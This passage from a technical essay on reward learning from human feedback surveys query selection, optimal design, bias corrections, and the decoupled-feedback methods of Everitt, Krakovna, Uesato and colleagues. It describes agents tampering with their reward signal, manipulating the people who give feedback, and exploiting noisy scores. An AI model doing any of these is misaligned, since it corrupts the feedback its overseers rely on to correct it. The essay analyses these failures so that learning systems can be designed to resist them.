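where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $r$ fits the answers $\mathcal{D}$ collected so far. If two reward models fit equally well, this picks the one with the higher peak, and people then judge the response at that peak. The payoff now matters. With $\alpha = 0.01$, raising the peak from 10 to 1,000 adds 9.9 to the total, which can make up for a much worse fit. (The version used in training measures rewards relative to a reference model's responses, so adding a constant to every reward has no effect, but a higher peak still helps.)

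Both methods build on direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The same network is therefore both the policy and the reward model, and it also generates the responses that people compare. The queries thus depend on the policy, which violates the first condition.

That alone doesn't make the process riggable. If people judge by fixed preferences, optimism helps the system find good responses sooner, and their answers will lower any estimate that was too high. Rigging becomes possible when the answer depends on whom the system asks, or how. An optimistic child who asks its mother about banking gets her approval every time, so nothing corrects its optimism.

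Later research found that some of these methods don't explore as intended. Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that a common form of the bonus has no effect on the resulting policy under the usual penalty. Under some related penalties, it favors responses that the reference model already produces often. They propose a corrected bonus that favors rare responses.

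Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, find a different fault in an earlier method called VPO. In their example, one response is worth 1 and two others are worth 0. The model keeps producing the two worthless responses because it hasn't ruled out that they are better than the good one. People then mostly compare those two with each other, which doesn't show whether either is better than the good one. With probability at least 16%, the model stays well short of the best policy for an exponentially long time. Li and Yan suggest comparing responses from the current model with responses from the previous one.

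A more recent method, by Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculates the uncertainty from past comparisons:

$$b = c\,\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}$$

Here $\psi$ is a list of numbers describing how two responses differ, $V$ summarizes these differences for the pairs people have already compared, and $c$ sets the scale. The bonus $b$ is large for comparisons unlike any earlier ones. It doesn't depend on which response won, so a separate selector could use it as an acquisition function. Their method instead adds it to the policy's own training objective, where it encourages responses whose quality is uncertain but might be very high.

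### A rule that adapts and stays separate

Ellis and colleagues define adaptive querying as $Q_k = \pi(\mathcal{D}_{k-1})$, where $\mathcal{D}_{k-1}$ is the record of the first $k-1$ questions and answers. (Their $\pi$ is the selection rule, not the agent's policy.) This matches the first of the four conditions, except that it leaves out the outside randomness. A selector based on information gain satisfies the condition as long as its starting probabilities, answer model and candidate pool are independent of the policy. The pool often depends on the policy, since many systems, including the original one, use clips of the policy's own behavior in their questions.

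If the other three conditions hold too, the learned reward function has the same distribution under every policy. This is true even if the rule adapts its questions to earlier answers. For example, if the first answer rules out medicine, the next question can be about which kind of banking to go into. A policy that reads the record could predict that question perfectly but couldn't change it.

The guarantee also doesn't depend on how quickly the rule learns. Bıyık and colleagues offered a proof that picking the best question at each step comes close to the best possible sequence of questions. But Ellis and colleagues report that a later paper by Bıyık and others acknowledged that no such guarantee was known for information gain.

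The selector can also decide when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each question's information gain and stop when every remaining question's cost exceeds its gain. This stopping rule satisfies the fourth condition if the policy can't affect the costs. If the cost were the user's time, measured while the robot worked, the robot could end the questioning early by keeping its user busy.

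A current example of an adaptive selector comes from Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Their robot first learns from demonstrations, which tend to cover some features of a task better than others. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to people. The robot sorts the features into three groups and sets its starting probabilities accordingly:

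- For features that the demonstrations covered well, it keeps what it has learned.
- For features that they covered badly, it discards what it has learned and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- For features that a language model judges irrelevant to the task, it assumes weights near zero.

The robot then chooses questions by information gain. Most of its uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so this rule picks pairs of movements that differ in those features. The pairs come from a bank of movements generated in advance, and the robot updates its probabilities after every answer. The policy cannot influence the questions as long as the robot picks its final movements only after questioning ends.

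Merker and colleagues compared this with ordinary information gain in two simulated tasks, with either one or two neglected features. They measured the true reward of the movements the robot ended up ranking highest. Averaged over 20 set-ups, their method scored 13.0% higher after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in a task where the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at them.

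They also ran a study with 12 people, who answered ten questions per task with and without the new starting probabilities. In half the conditions, the robot said which feature it was unsure about and asked people to focus on it. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers gave the robot the correct grouping of the features, so the study doesn't test what happens when the robot groups them wrongly.

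In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the explanations helped at first, but the results got worse as the questions went on. The simulated people considered only the feature that the robot had named, so their answers didn't show how to balance it against the others. Some participants in the study raised a similar concern, and one said they weren't sure how much priority the named feature should get.

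### Two people who disagree

In the world BD, where the child already knows both answers, asking either parent gains 0 bits, so the tie-breaking rule determines the child's career. If the selector takes the first name on its list, the career depends on how someone ordered the list. If the selector lets the policy break ties, the child asks its mother, and question selection is no longer separate from reward optimization in the case the separation was meant to handle. A selector that subtracts a penalty for each question would ask neither parent.

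Some uncertainty about the parents' answers would break the tie, but for a bad reason. Suppose the mother is equally likely to say either career, while the father is 90% likely to say "doctor". If the aim is to learn the parents' opinions, asking her gains 1 bit and asking him gains 0.47 bits. The selector asks the mother because her answer is harder to predict, which has nothing to do with whether her opinion should count for more.

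One solution is to decide explicitly how much each person counts. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a system in which an AI model guesses most people's preferences, and a limited budget pays for real answers to some of the questions. The value of asking person $i$ about question $j$ is roughly

$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M} \times w_i \times (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}$$

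Here $s_{ij}$ is the estimated error that a real answer would remove, and $M$ is the number of questions per person. The weight $w_i$ is the priority that the designer gives person $i$, and $U_i$ measures how accurately the data already represent that person's preferences. The term $\varepsilon$ is a small fixed constant. If $\rho$ is less than 1, the last factor favors people whom the data represent poorly.

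Ding and colleagues prove that maximizing average accuracy can leave one group badly represented even when the budget could have met every group's needs. In their experiments, which gave priority to a chosen group and to people whom the data represented badly, real answers to 20% of the questions closed 75–86% of the gap between training on AI guesses alone and training on real answers alone. Their selector picks every question before it sees any answers, and the model whose guesses it uses stays frozen, so the policy being trained can't affect which questions are picked. The designer still has to decide how much weight to give these priorities, which is a moral judgment.

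### Noisy answers

Choosing questions by information gain works well with unreliable people if the answer model describes them correctly. In the gridworld with the expert and the fool, asking the fool provides no information, so an information-gain selector would always ask the expert.

This advantage also appeared with real people. In the user studies in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), each participant answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal. Learning was significantly faster with information gain. The paper also found fewer wrong answers with information gain, especially early on.

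The advantage disappears when the answer model is wrong. Suppose the model gives the coin-tosser a 90% chance of being right. The selector then calculates an expected gain of 0.53 bits, and after one answer it assigns 90% probability to a career that is wrong half the time. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers by assuming a 10% chance that a person responds at random, but this applies the same rate to careful and careless people.

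Bias is harder to deal with than random error. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) studies a language model judge that answers in place of people. An active selector changes which comparisons the judge answers, and therefore which of its biases most affect the learned reward, which can move that reward away from what people want. The policy doesn't cause any of these errors, so separation doesn't prevent them.

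### A selector that plans ahead

The selectors so far look only one question ahead. A selector that plans over a long series of questions may have an incentive to change the people it asks. The formula for information gain subtracts people's own uncertainty about their answers, so a selector can gain more information in total by first making people more decisive.

Suppose a person's answers match their preference 90% of the time, and the selector has two questions left. Two ordinary questions gain 0.74 bits in total, with 0.53 coming from the first. The selector could instead use the first question to get the person to commit to a firm view. That question gains no information, but it makes the second answer completely reliable, so the second question gains 1 bit. A selector that looks only one step ahead asks an ordinary question first because that gains more immediately, while one that plans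 for both questions gets the person to commit first because that gains more in total.

That might be harmless if the first question helped the person think, but the question could also push them into a view they didn't hold before. If the selector gets credit for learning what the person thinks now, the question is worth 1 bit either way. A selector that pushes the person is like the agent that picks its reward function at random instead of waiting for a human, since both create the fact they then learn. Giving credit only for learning what the person thought before the questioning would remove the benefit of pushing them, provided the answer model tracked how each question changed their view.

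Strictly, this violates the second condition, because the later answer now depends on an earlier question, but a small change to the proof covers this case. If the record is the same under two policies up to some round, the person has heard the same questions and so gives the same next answer. The policy therefore still has no influence over the learned reward function, even while the selector is changing what people want.

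Developers already train selectors on the long-term results of their questions, although not yet to change anyone's mind. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask questions that help an agent complete a task. At a given step, they tried eight different questions, continued each run to the end, and trained the model to prefer questions that led to more of the necessary evidence. On one benchmark, the trained model found 89.5% of this evidence, while the same model without this training found 78.3% with the same number of questions.

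In that training, the questions were searches over a fixed set of paragraphs, which don't change when a model searches them. If people answered the questions instead, the same training could reward the model for asking questions that make people's later answers easier to predict.

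## Question lists fixed in advance or drawn at random

A selector that ignores people's answers can't plan around how its questions will change them. It might work through a list that someone wrote before the first answer arrived, or draw questions at random with probabilities that its designers know. The draw can also decide when to ask, and the designers can hide that timing from the policy. These designs secure different parts of the four conditions:

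| Condition | Fixed list | Random draw, known probabilities | Random draw, hidden timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy can't affect the queries | Yes | Yes, if the probabilities and random numbers come from outside | Same as for any random draw |
| The policy can't affect the answers | Only if people answer before it acts | Only if people answer before it acts | No, but the policy can't time its efforts |
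| The learning rule stays fixed | Needs a separate guarantee | Needs a separate guarantee | Needs a separate guarantee |
| The policy can't end the questioning | Yes, if people answer the whole list | Yes, if the number of draws is fixed | Same as for any random draw |

A question list is fixed only if it specifies particular behaviors. The wording of "Compare the robot's last two trips" stays the same every day, but the trips themselves depend on the policy.

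Hiding when a question will be asked matters if the policy is already acting while people answer. Suppose the selector will ask the father once in the next ten days, and he would say "doctor". By doing him a favor that costs 1 point, the child can get him to say "banker" for that day. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1, so a child that knows the day does the favor and gains 8 points overall. If the child doesn't know the day and all ten are equally likely, a favor raises the expected payoff by only 0.9 points, which is less than it costs. But if banking paid 1,000, the child would do a favor every day, and a single favor that permanently changed the father's mind would be worth it whether banking paid 10 or 1,000.

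The process is still riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, because a favor can shift the result even when the policy gains nothing from it. Hiding the timing of queries also stops helping if the policy can detect when one is due.

### Exploring first and asking later

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm called REGIME that finishes exploring before anyone answers a question. It works as follows:

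1. The agent explores without any reward and builds a model of how its actions change the environment.
2. The algorithm uses this model to choose $N$ pairs of exploratory policies.
3. The agent runs each pair once and records what happens.
4. People say which of the two recordings they prefer, for all $N$ pairs.
5. The learner finds the reward function that makes these answers most likely.
6. The agent adopts the policy that scores best under that reward function.

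In step 2, $\hat\phi(\pi)$ is a list of numbers describing how policy $\pi$ is expected to behave. The algorithm chooses the $n$th pair, $\pi^0$ and $\pi^1$, to maximize

$$\big\|\hat\phi(\pi^0) - \hat\phi(\pi^1)\big\|_{\hat\Sigma_n^{-1}}$$

where $\hat\Sigma_n$ keeps a running total of the differences in the earlier pairs. A difference counts for less if earlier pairs already differed in the same way, so the list gradually covers everything the reward might depend on.

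The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, that people answer according to the logistic formula, and that exploration produces an accurate enough model of the environment. With high probability, the final policy then comes within $\epsilon$ of the best available one, as long as the number of queries is at least about

$$N_{\text{hum}} = \tilde{O}\left(\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

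This leaves out logarithms, the length of an episode, and limits on the size of the features and weights. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of queries.

The factor $\kappa$ can make the bound very large because it grows exponentially with the maximum total reward. It is the largest value of $1/\sigma'(x)$ for any reward gap $x$ up to that maximum. Raising the maximum from 1 to 5 multiplies $\kappa^2$ by about 870. When the gap is very large, people nearly always give the same answer, so their answers reveal little about its size. Zhan and colleagues also analyze a version in which people compare single actions instead of whole recordings. There $\kappa$ depends on how much difference one action can make, which is usually much less than the total reward.

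An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues alternated between exploring and asking people questions, and the number of answers it needed grew with the square of the number of states in the environment. With REGIME, a larger environment requires more exploration but no more answers, provided the number of features stays the same. People can also answer REGIME's questions in parallel, without waiting for the agent.

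REGIME's exploratory policies affect which behaviors people see, but question selection stays separate from reward optimization because the algorithm chooses those policies for their coverage, before there is a learned reward to maximize. The same recordings can also be shown to a second group of people with different preferences, as long as the same features describe what they want. Exploration could still change people's opinions by accident, so the second condition has to hold for the exploring agent too.

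### Choosing the comparisons

REGIME's rule for choosing pairs comes from optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics that works out which measurements to make before anyone makes them. For a list of comparisons, let $z_i$ be the difference in features between the two behaviors in pair $i$, and let $w_i$ be the share of questions that go to that pair. The design matrix is

$$V_w = \sum_i w_i\, z_i z_i^\top$$

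A D-optimal design chooses the shares that maximize $\log\det V_w$, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible reward weights. If people's answers are scores with constant noise, the shares can be calculated without any answers.

Suppose a robot that carries coffee has 100 candidate pairs of movements. In 99 of them, the movements differ by one unit of speed, and in the other pair they differ by one unit of distance from people. If the distance pair gets a share $p$ of the questions, the determinant is $p(1-p)$. Choosing pairs uniformly gives $p = 0.01$ and a determinant of 0.0099, while the D-optimal design gives $p = 0.5$ and a determinant of 0.25. For the same noise and number of questions, the variance of the estimated distance weight is proportional to $1/p$, so the D-optimal design reduces it by a factor of 50.

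That 2 is also the number of features, $d$. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, the D-optimal design also minimizes the largest variance among the candidate questions (a criterion known as G-optimality), and the minimum equals $d$. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extend the theorem to questions in which people score or rank several answers at once, and call their method Dope. An optimal design never needs more than $d(d+1)/2$ different questions, however many candidates there are. When people give scores, the largest squared prediction error after $n$ questions is about $d^2/n$. For uniform sampling from $L$ candidates, the same analysis can give only about $dL/n$ in cases like the coffee robot's.

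Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope on 2,000 questions from each of two public data sets. It matched the best results of the other methods with 150 queries instead of 500 on one, and 300 instead of 1,000 on the other. The feedback was simulated with the same kind of choice model that the learner assumed, so the method would probably do less well with real people. Mukherjee and colleagues saw no benefit from a more adaptive design in comparisons of just two answers, although a fixed list can lose information by not adapting.

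With comparisons, unlike scores, the best list depends on the reward that the list is supposed to reveal, because under the logistic formula a comparison is less informative when one behavior is much better than the other. Dope avoids this by using a lower limit on the information in each comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that optimal-design methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) proves that, even with an approximately optimal design, the loss from acting on the learned reward shrinks roughly as $d/\sqrt{T}$ with $T$ labeled comparisons.

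More recent work designs the list for the final policy instead of the reward model. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, point out that a language model can write extra responses cheaply, while human judgments are expensive. They generate many responses to each prompt and choose which pairs to label by minimizing

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_w^{\dagger}\big)$$

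Here $\Sigma_w$ measures how precisely the chosen comparisons determine each direction in the model's parameters, $\dagger$ marks a generalized inverse, and $I$ measures how much an error in each direction would change the policy. An uncertain direction that has little effect on the policy therefore gets few questions. Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, and both are proportional to this trace divided by the number of comparisons.

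Both matrices depend on the best policy's parameters, which nobody knows yet. Han and colleagues substitute those of the reference model (the model before preference training) and prove that this works well if the two are close. In a simulation with 200 prompts and 16 responses to each, the shortfall was 4–44% smaller than with Dope. Comparing the reference model's most frequent responses did badly in their simulations. The reference model generates all the responses before any feedback arrives, so the policy trained afterward can't affect the list.

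Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal and G-optimal designs choose questions based only on how uncertain a comparison is. If the reward gap between two responses is probably between 2 and 6, the first response is clearly better, and another question about them won't change the ranking. If the gap is probably between −0.5 and 0.5, there is less uncertainty about its size, but the better response is still unknown. Zhao and Jun would ask about the second pair. A list written in advance can't do this, because it takes answers to show which pairs are close. However, they aim to rank every pair correctly, and a policy loses little by choosing the worse of two responses that are nearly equal in value.

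### Undoing a skewed draw

With a random draw, a learner that knows the probability of each query can correct for the selector asking about some behaviors more than others. Suppose an agent shows two kinds of behavior, with 1,000 examples of each. The selector queries each example of the first kind with probability 0.9 and each of the second with probability 0.1. People approve of 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second. On average, they see 900 examples of the first kind and approve of 720, and see 100 of the second and approve of 20. The raw approval rate is 740 out of 1,000, or 0.74, but the true rate over all 2,000 examples is 0.5.

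The correction is to divide each answer $y_i$ by the probability $p_i$ of asking for it:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{queried}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, or inverse-probability weighting. The weighting turns the 720 approvals into 720/0.9 = 800 and the 20 into 20/0.1 = 200, so the estimate is (800 + 200)/2,000 = 0.5.

The corrected estimate is right on average but can be noisy. Each answer about the second kind of behavior stands in for ten, so a few lucky or unlucky draws can move the result a long way. If the selector decides on each example independently, the standard error is $\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2(1-p_i)/p_i}$. All the designs below use 1,000 queries on average:

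| Probability of querying each kind | Standard error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.070 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.022 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.016 |

The 0.7 and 0.3 design is halfway between the skewed design and the even one, and it beats both. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, turn this into a general method. They build on Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, where a model predicts every answer and people mostly label the cases in which the model is unsure. For a prediction $f(X)$ and a true answer $Y$, the part of the variance that depends on the query probability $p(X)$ is proportional to

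$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - f(X))^2\left(\frac{1}{p(X)} - 1\right)\right]$$

The variance of the estimate becomes very large if the model is confidently wrong, because the selector then rarely selects the cases with the largest errors. In survey data on approval of a presidential candidate, for example, a poorly trained model made active sampling less accurate than uniform sampling. Li and colleagues mix the model's probabilities with uniform ones and estimate which mixture gives the least variance. If they estimate the mixture well, the result for large samples is at least as good as with either design alone.

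Letting the policy set the probabilities is unsafe, even though the correction works for any values above zero, because the policy can exploit the noise in the corrected scores. Suppose a behavior that people are certain to approve of is worth 1 point, and the policy has an alternative that is also worth 1. If the selector always asks about the behavior, the corrected score is 1 and the policy gets 1 either way. If the selector asks with probability 0.1, the corrected score is 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The policy can wait for the result and then take the better option, for an average of $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$. The average learned reward for the behavior is still 1, so the policy hasn't rigged it, but the policy gains 0.9 points that don't correspond to anything people want.

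### Correcting a selector that adapts

The probabilities don't have to stay the same throughout. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, study selectors that change them as answers come in. Active learning means choosing the most informative examples to label, which tend to be unusual or difficult, so a plain average over them misrepresents the whole pool. Suppose a selector picks $M$ examples from a pool of $N$ without repeats, and its $m$th pick was $r_m$ times as likely as it would have been in a uniform draw from the examples left. Farquhar and colleagues' weight for that example works out as

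$$v_m = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{r_m}\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

The resulting estimator is called LURE, for levelled unbiased risk estimator. Examples picked uniformly all get a weight of 1. With a pool of $N = 100$ examples and $M = 10$ picks, a first pick that was five times as likely as under uniform sampling gets a weight of 0.27, and one that was a fifth as likely gets 4.6. Simply dividing by the probability, as in the approval example, doesn't work here because each pick removes an example from the pool.

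The main requirement for the correction is that every remaining question has some chance of being selected. A selector that always picks the question with the highest information gain doesn't meet it, because every other question has zero probability. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking uniformly at random some of the time, or converting the information-gain scores into selection probabilities. Either change reduces the information gained per question but makes the correction possible.

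In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the correction improved a linear regression but slightly worsened neural networks trained to recognize images. They attribute this to two errors that partly cancel in the neural networks, since hard examples make a model look worse than it is and overfitting makes it look better. They recommend the correction for measuring a model's accuracy, where overfitting isn't an issue. A reward model is usually a large neural network, so the correction may be more useful for checking it than for training it.

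David MacKay gave a Bayesian reply in 1992, arguing that a learner that models the answers properly can ignore why it has these answers and not others. In the approval example, a learner that estimates a separate rate for each kind of behavior gets 0.8 and 0.2 without any weights. Only a learner that fits one rate to both kinds gets 0.74. Farquhar and colleagues answer that MacKay's argument assumes the model is right, which a designer often can't be sure of.

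Later work mostly uses these weights to test models. In 1,000 trials, *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) found an average error close to zero with LURE weights, while unweighted estimates from actively chosen data were biased. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) extended the approach to language models. But an unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to help. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports that LURE estimators designed for classification do no better than uniform sampling when a model writes longer answers. The paper instead groups the test questions by how much the meaning of a model's answers varies, and uses the groups to decide how many labels each one gets.

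### Why the number of questions matters

Even if the policy has no say in when the questioning ends, a selector can bias the result by stopping at the wrong time. Suppose people approve of a behavior with probability $\mu$, and the selector keeps asking until the first approval. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that the average measured approval rate is then

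$$\frac{\mu \ln(1/\mu)}{1-\mu}$$

When the true approval rate is 50%, the measured rate averages 69%. Half the time the first answer is an approval, and the selector stops with a measured rate of 100%.

Asking more about behaviors that have done well so far has the opposite effect, making the measured approval rate too low on average. Suppose the selector asks once, and asks again only if the first answer is an approval. With a true rate of 0.5, the measured rate is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.375. The average is too low because a second answer can lower the rate after an approval, but the selector never asks again after a disapproval. Shin and colleagues prove that both effects are general, so the measured rate could be too high or too low if a selector does both.

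Stopping at random, without regard to the answers, doesn't bias the average but adds noise to weighted estimates. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, study this for selectors that toss a separate, possibly biased coin for each example. In the approval example with even probabilities, the number of queries varies around 1,000, and the standard error is 0.016. Drawing exactly 1,000 reduces it to 0.011. Their method in effect repeats all the tosses until they select the required number of examples, with the coins adjusted so that each example keeps its intended probability. They prove that, in large samples, this is never worse than letting the number vary.

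When the number of queries varies, the policy can also influence it. For example, if each hour of work carries a 10% chance of a query, the policy can avoid queries by finishing early. Fixing the number in advance removes that option.

*Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) explains that the probabilities Bayesian learners reach after a given set of answers are the same whatever the reason for stopping. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) argue that this fully protects learners from the problems of optional stopping only if their priors represent what they really believe. The protection can fail when priors are chosen by default or for convenience, as they usually are in practice.

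The problem is worse when the learner's model is wrong. Suppose the learner considers only two possible approval rates, 1/2 and 3/4. Each approval multiplies the odds in favor of 3/4 by 1.5, and each disapproval halves them. If the true rate is about 63%, these effects balance on average, so the odds never settle and eventually become arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low. A policy that could decide when to stop could therefore make the odds favor either rate just by waiting.

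## Feedback on actions the agent did not take

Designers can fix every question in advance and still get bad answers, because a policy that is already acting can affect what people say or what the learner records. If the agent's latest action can distort the next answer, one way to limit the damage is to ask about a different action or situation.

### Self-observing states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making it show the maximum reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot gets a reading only for the state it is in, so every reading for the shower comes from the short-circuited sensor. The paper calls states that can be observed only from within "self-observing". If the reading in a self-observing state is too high,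 no reading from another state can contradict it.

In their model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and a state is corrupt if the two differ. Without further assumptions, no agent can be sure of doing well. Any true reward function can be reversed, so that a state worth 0.9 becomes worth 0.1, and some pattern of corruption makes the two cases look identical to the agent. Its average true rewards in the two cases add up to 1 whatever it does, so it can do well in one only by doing badly in the other.

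Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues therefore assume that the designers have made some states safe, such as those in which the robot is back in the lab, and that at most $q$ of the other states are corrupt. These assumptions aren't enough with ordinary feedback. Everitt et al. construct environments with $n$ risky states in which an agent's long-run loss is $1 - 1/n$ per step, close to the largest loss possible. Even an agent that treats its readings purely as evidence about the true reward can lose this much, because nothing it observes shows which states are corrupt.

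Their remedy is decoupled reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets a reading about a randomly chosen state that may not be the one it is in. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. The table writes the rewards of states 1 and 2 as a pair:

| Feedback | Reading in state 1 | Reading in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
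| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), since that would make both readings wrong. With decoupled feedback, it gets the same two values from either state. Any answer other than (0, 1) would require both states to be corrupt, so (0, 1) must be right.

The general theorem requires that the agent can observe the reward of every state either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ different states. If so, some policy learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected time. The proof is a majority vote. A reading from a safe state is always right, and among $2q + 1$ readings at most $q$ are wrong, so at least $q + 1$ agree on the true value. (The two-state example falls one observer short of this condition. It works because the two readings happen to agree. If they had differed, the agent would have needed a third.)

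The expected time is finite but can still be very long. Its upper bound is $4D|A|^{2D}|S|^3$ steps, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $D$ bounds the expected travel time between any two states by the best route. With 10 states, 4 actions and $D = 5$, the bound is about 21 billion steps. The proof has the agent wander at random, so a sensible search would presumably be much faster.

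The theorem helps to compare sources of feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state is observed only from itself, so the theorem's condition fails as soon as any state might be corrupt. An agent that learns by watching a person act learns mainly about nearby states, so each state may still have too few observers. Stories can describe any state from almost anywhere, and a person in the lab can evaluate any situation from a safe state. For example, the shower robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea.

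This relaxes the second of the four conditions for separation. The policy can affect an answer by choosing where the agent is when the answer arrives, but enough answers from other places will outvote the corrupted ones. This assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state the question is about. If people everywhere have the same mistaken view of showers, all the observers will agree on the wrong value. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues say that handling such errors probably requires different assumptions.

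### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a method for training neural networks. The feedback is approval, a score for how good an action is overall, including its later consequences, so the policy only has to maximize approval for its present action. The agent asks about an action in its current state, but it draws that action separately from the one it takes.

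Each round of the policy-gradient version, DA-PG, works as follows:

1. The agent observes the current state $s$.
2. It draws an action $a$ from its policy $\pi$, and independently draws a query $k$ from the same policy.
3. It carries out $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$.
4. It receives a score $\tilde d$ for $k$. This is the person's true approval, $\delta(s,k)$, after any corruption in $s'$.
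5. It updates the policy's parameters by $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A higher score gives $k$ a larger push toward being chosen again.

The action $a$ doesn't appear in step 5, so the algorithm reinforces only the query. Setting $k = a$ in step 2 gives the ordinary, coupled algorithm.

Uesato and colleagues compare decoupled approval to having a person score each proposed action before the agent carries it out. Scoring first would prevent the action from corrupting its score, but the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval gives similar protection without the wait.

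This separation is only partial. The policy determines how likely each query is, and nobody is asked about an action that the policy never considers. Its actions can also still corrupt the answers. So the first two of the four conditions fail, and the design removes only the link between taking an action and getting a score for that same action. The benefit is that the questions follow the policy's current behavior.

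The guarantee covers corruption that adds some amount $c_{s'}$ to the score, where $c_{s'}$ depends on the state the agent has reached but not on the query. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

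The last term splits into two factors because $a$, which determines the corruption, is independent of $k$. Its second factor is always zero:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \sum_k \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The corruption therefore drops out of the average update, which is the same as if nobody could tamper with the scores. In the coupled algorithm, one action determines both the corruption and the gradient, so the term doesn't split. Even when the corruption drops out on average, a large $c_{s'}$ still makes individual updates noisier.

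The person giving approval doesn't need to recognize tampering. If an action corrupts the scores in a way nobody has thought of, the algorithm still has no incentive to favor it, as long as every query gets the same bonus.

### When tampering raises its own score

Suppose an agent can either do useful work, which earns an approval of 1, or tamper with the scores, which earns 0. Tampering adds 5 to the score that the agent receives in that round. If the policy tampers with probability $p$, the average scores are:

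| Design | Score for work | Score for tampering | Which one wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 1 | 5 | Tampering |
| Decoupled, bonus reaches every query | $1 + 5p$ | $5p$ | Work, by 1 |
| Decoupled, bonus reaches only queries about tampering | 1 | $5p$ | Tampering if $p > 0.2$ |

In the middle row, tampering raises both scores equally, so work keeps the higher score even if the agent tampers almost all the time. In the bottom row, the bonus applies only when the agent happens to tamper and ask about tampering in the same round.

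Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises the score specifically for queries about itself. For example, an assistant might send its user an article arguing that assistants should send more such articles. The user would then rate that action in particular more highly, and the proof would no longer apply.

For a policy with a single adjustable parameter that sets $p$, the average push toward tampering in the bottom row is proportional to $p(1-p)(5p-1)$, which is negative below $p = 0.2$ and positive above it. A policy that starts by tampering 10% of the time will therefore tend to stop, while one that starts at 30% will tend to tamper more and more. The threshold is the difference in true approval divided by the bonus, so a bonus of 100 would lower it to 1%.

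Decoupling can therefore work against self-aggrandizing actions if they are rare enough at the start. Uesato and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to guarantee this, but they don't prove it. A guarantee would also have to allow for bad luck, because a few rounds in which the agent both tampers and asks about tampering could push a policy over the threshold.

### A leak through the changing policy

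Drawing the action and the query independently in each round doesn't make them independent across all of training. Uesato and colleagues found this in their other algorithm, DA-QL, which is based on Q-learning and keeps a running estimate of each action's score.

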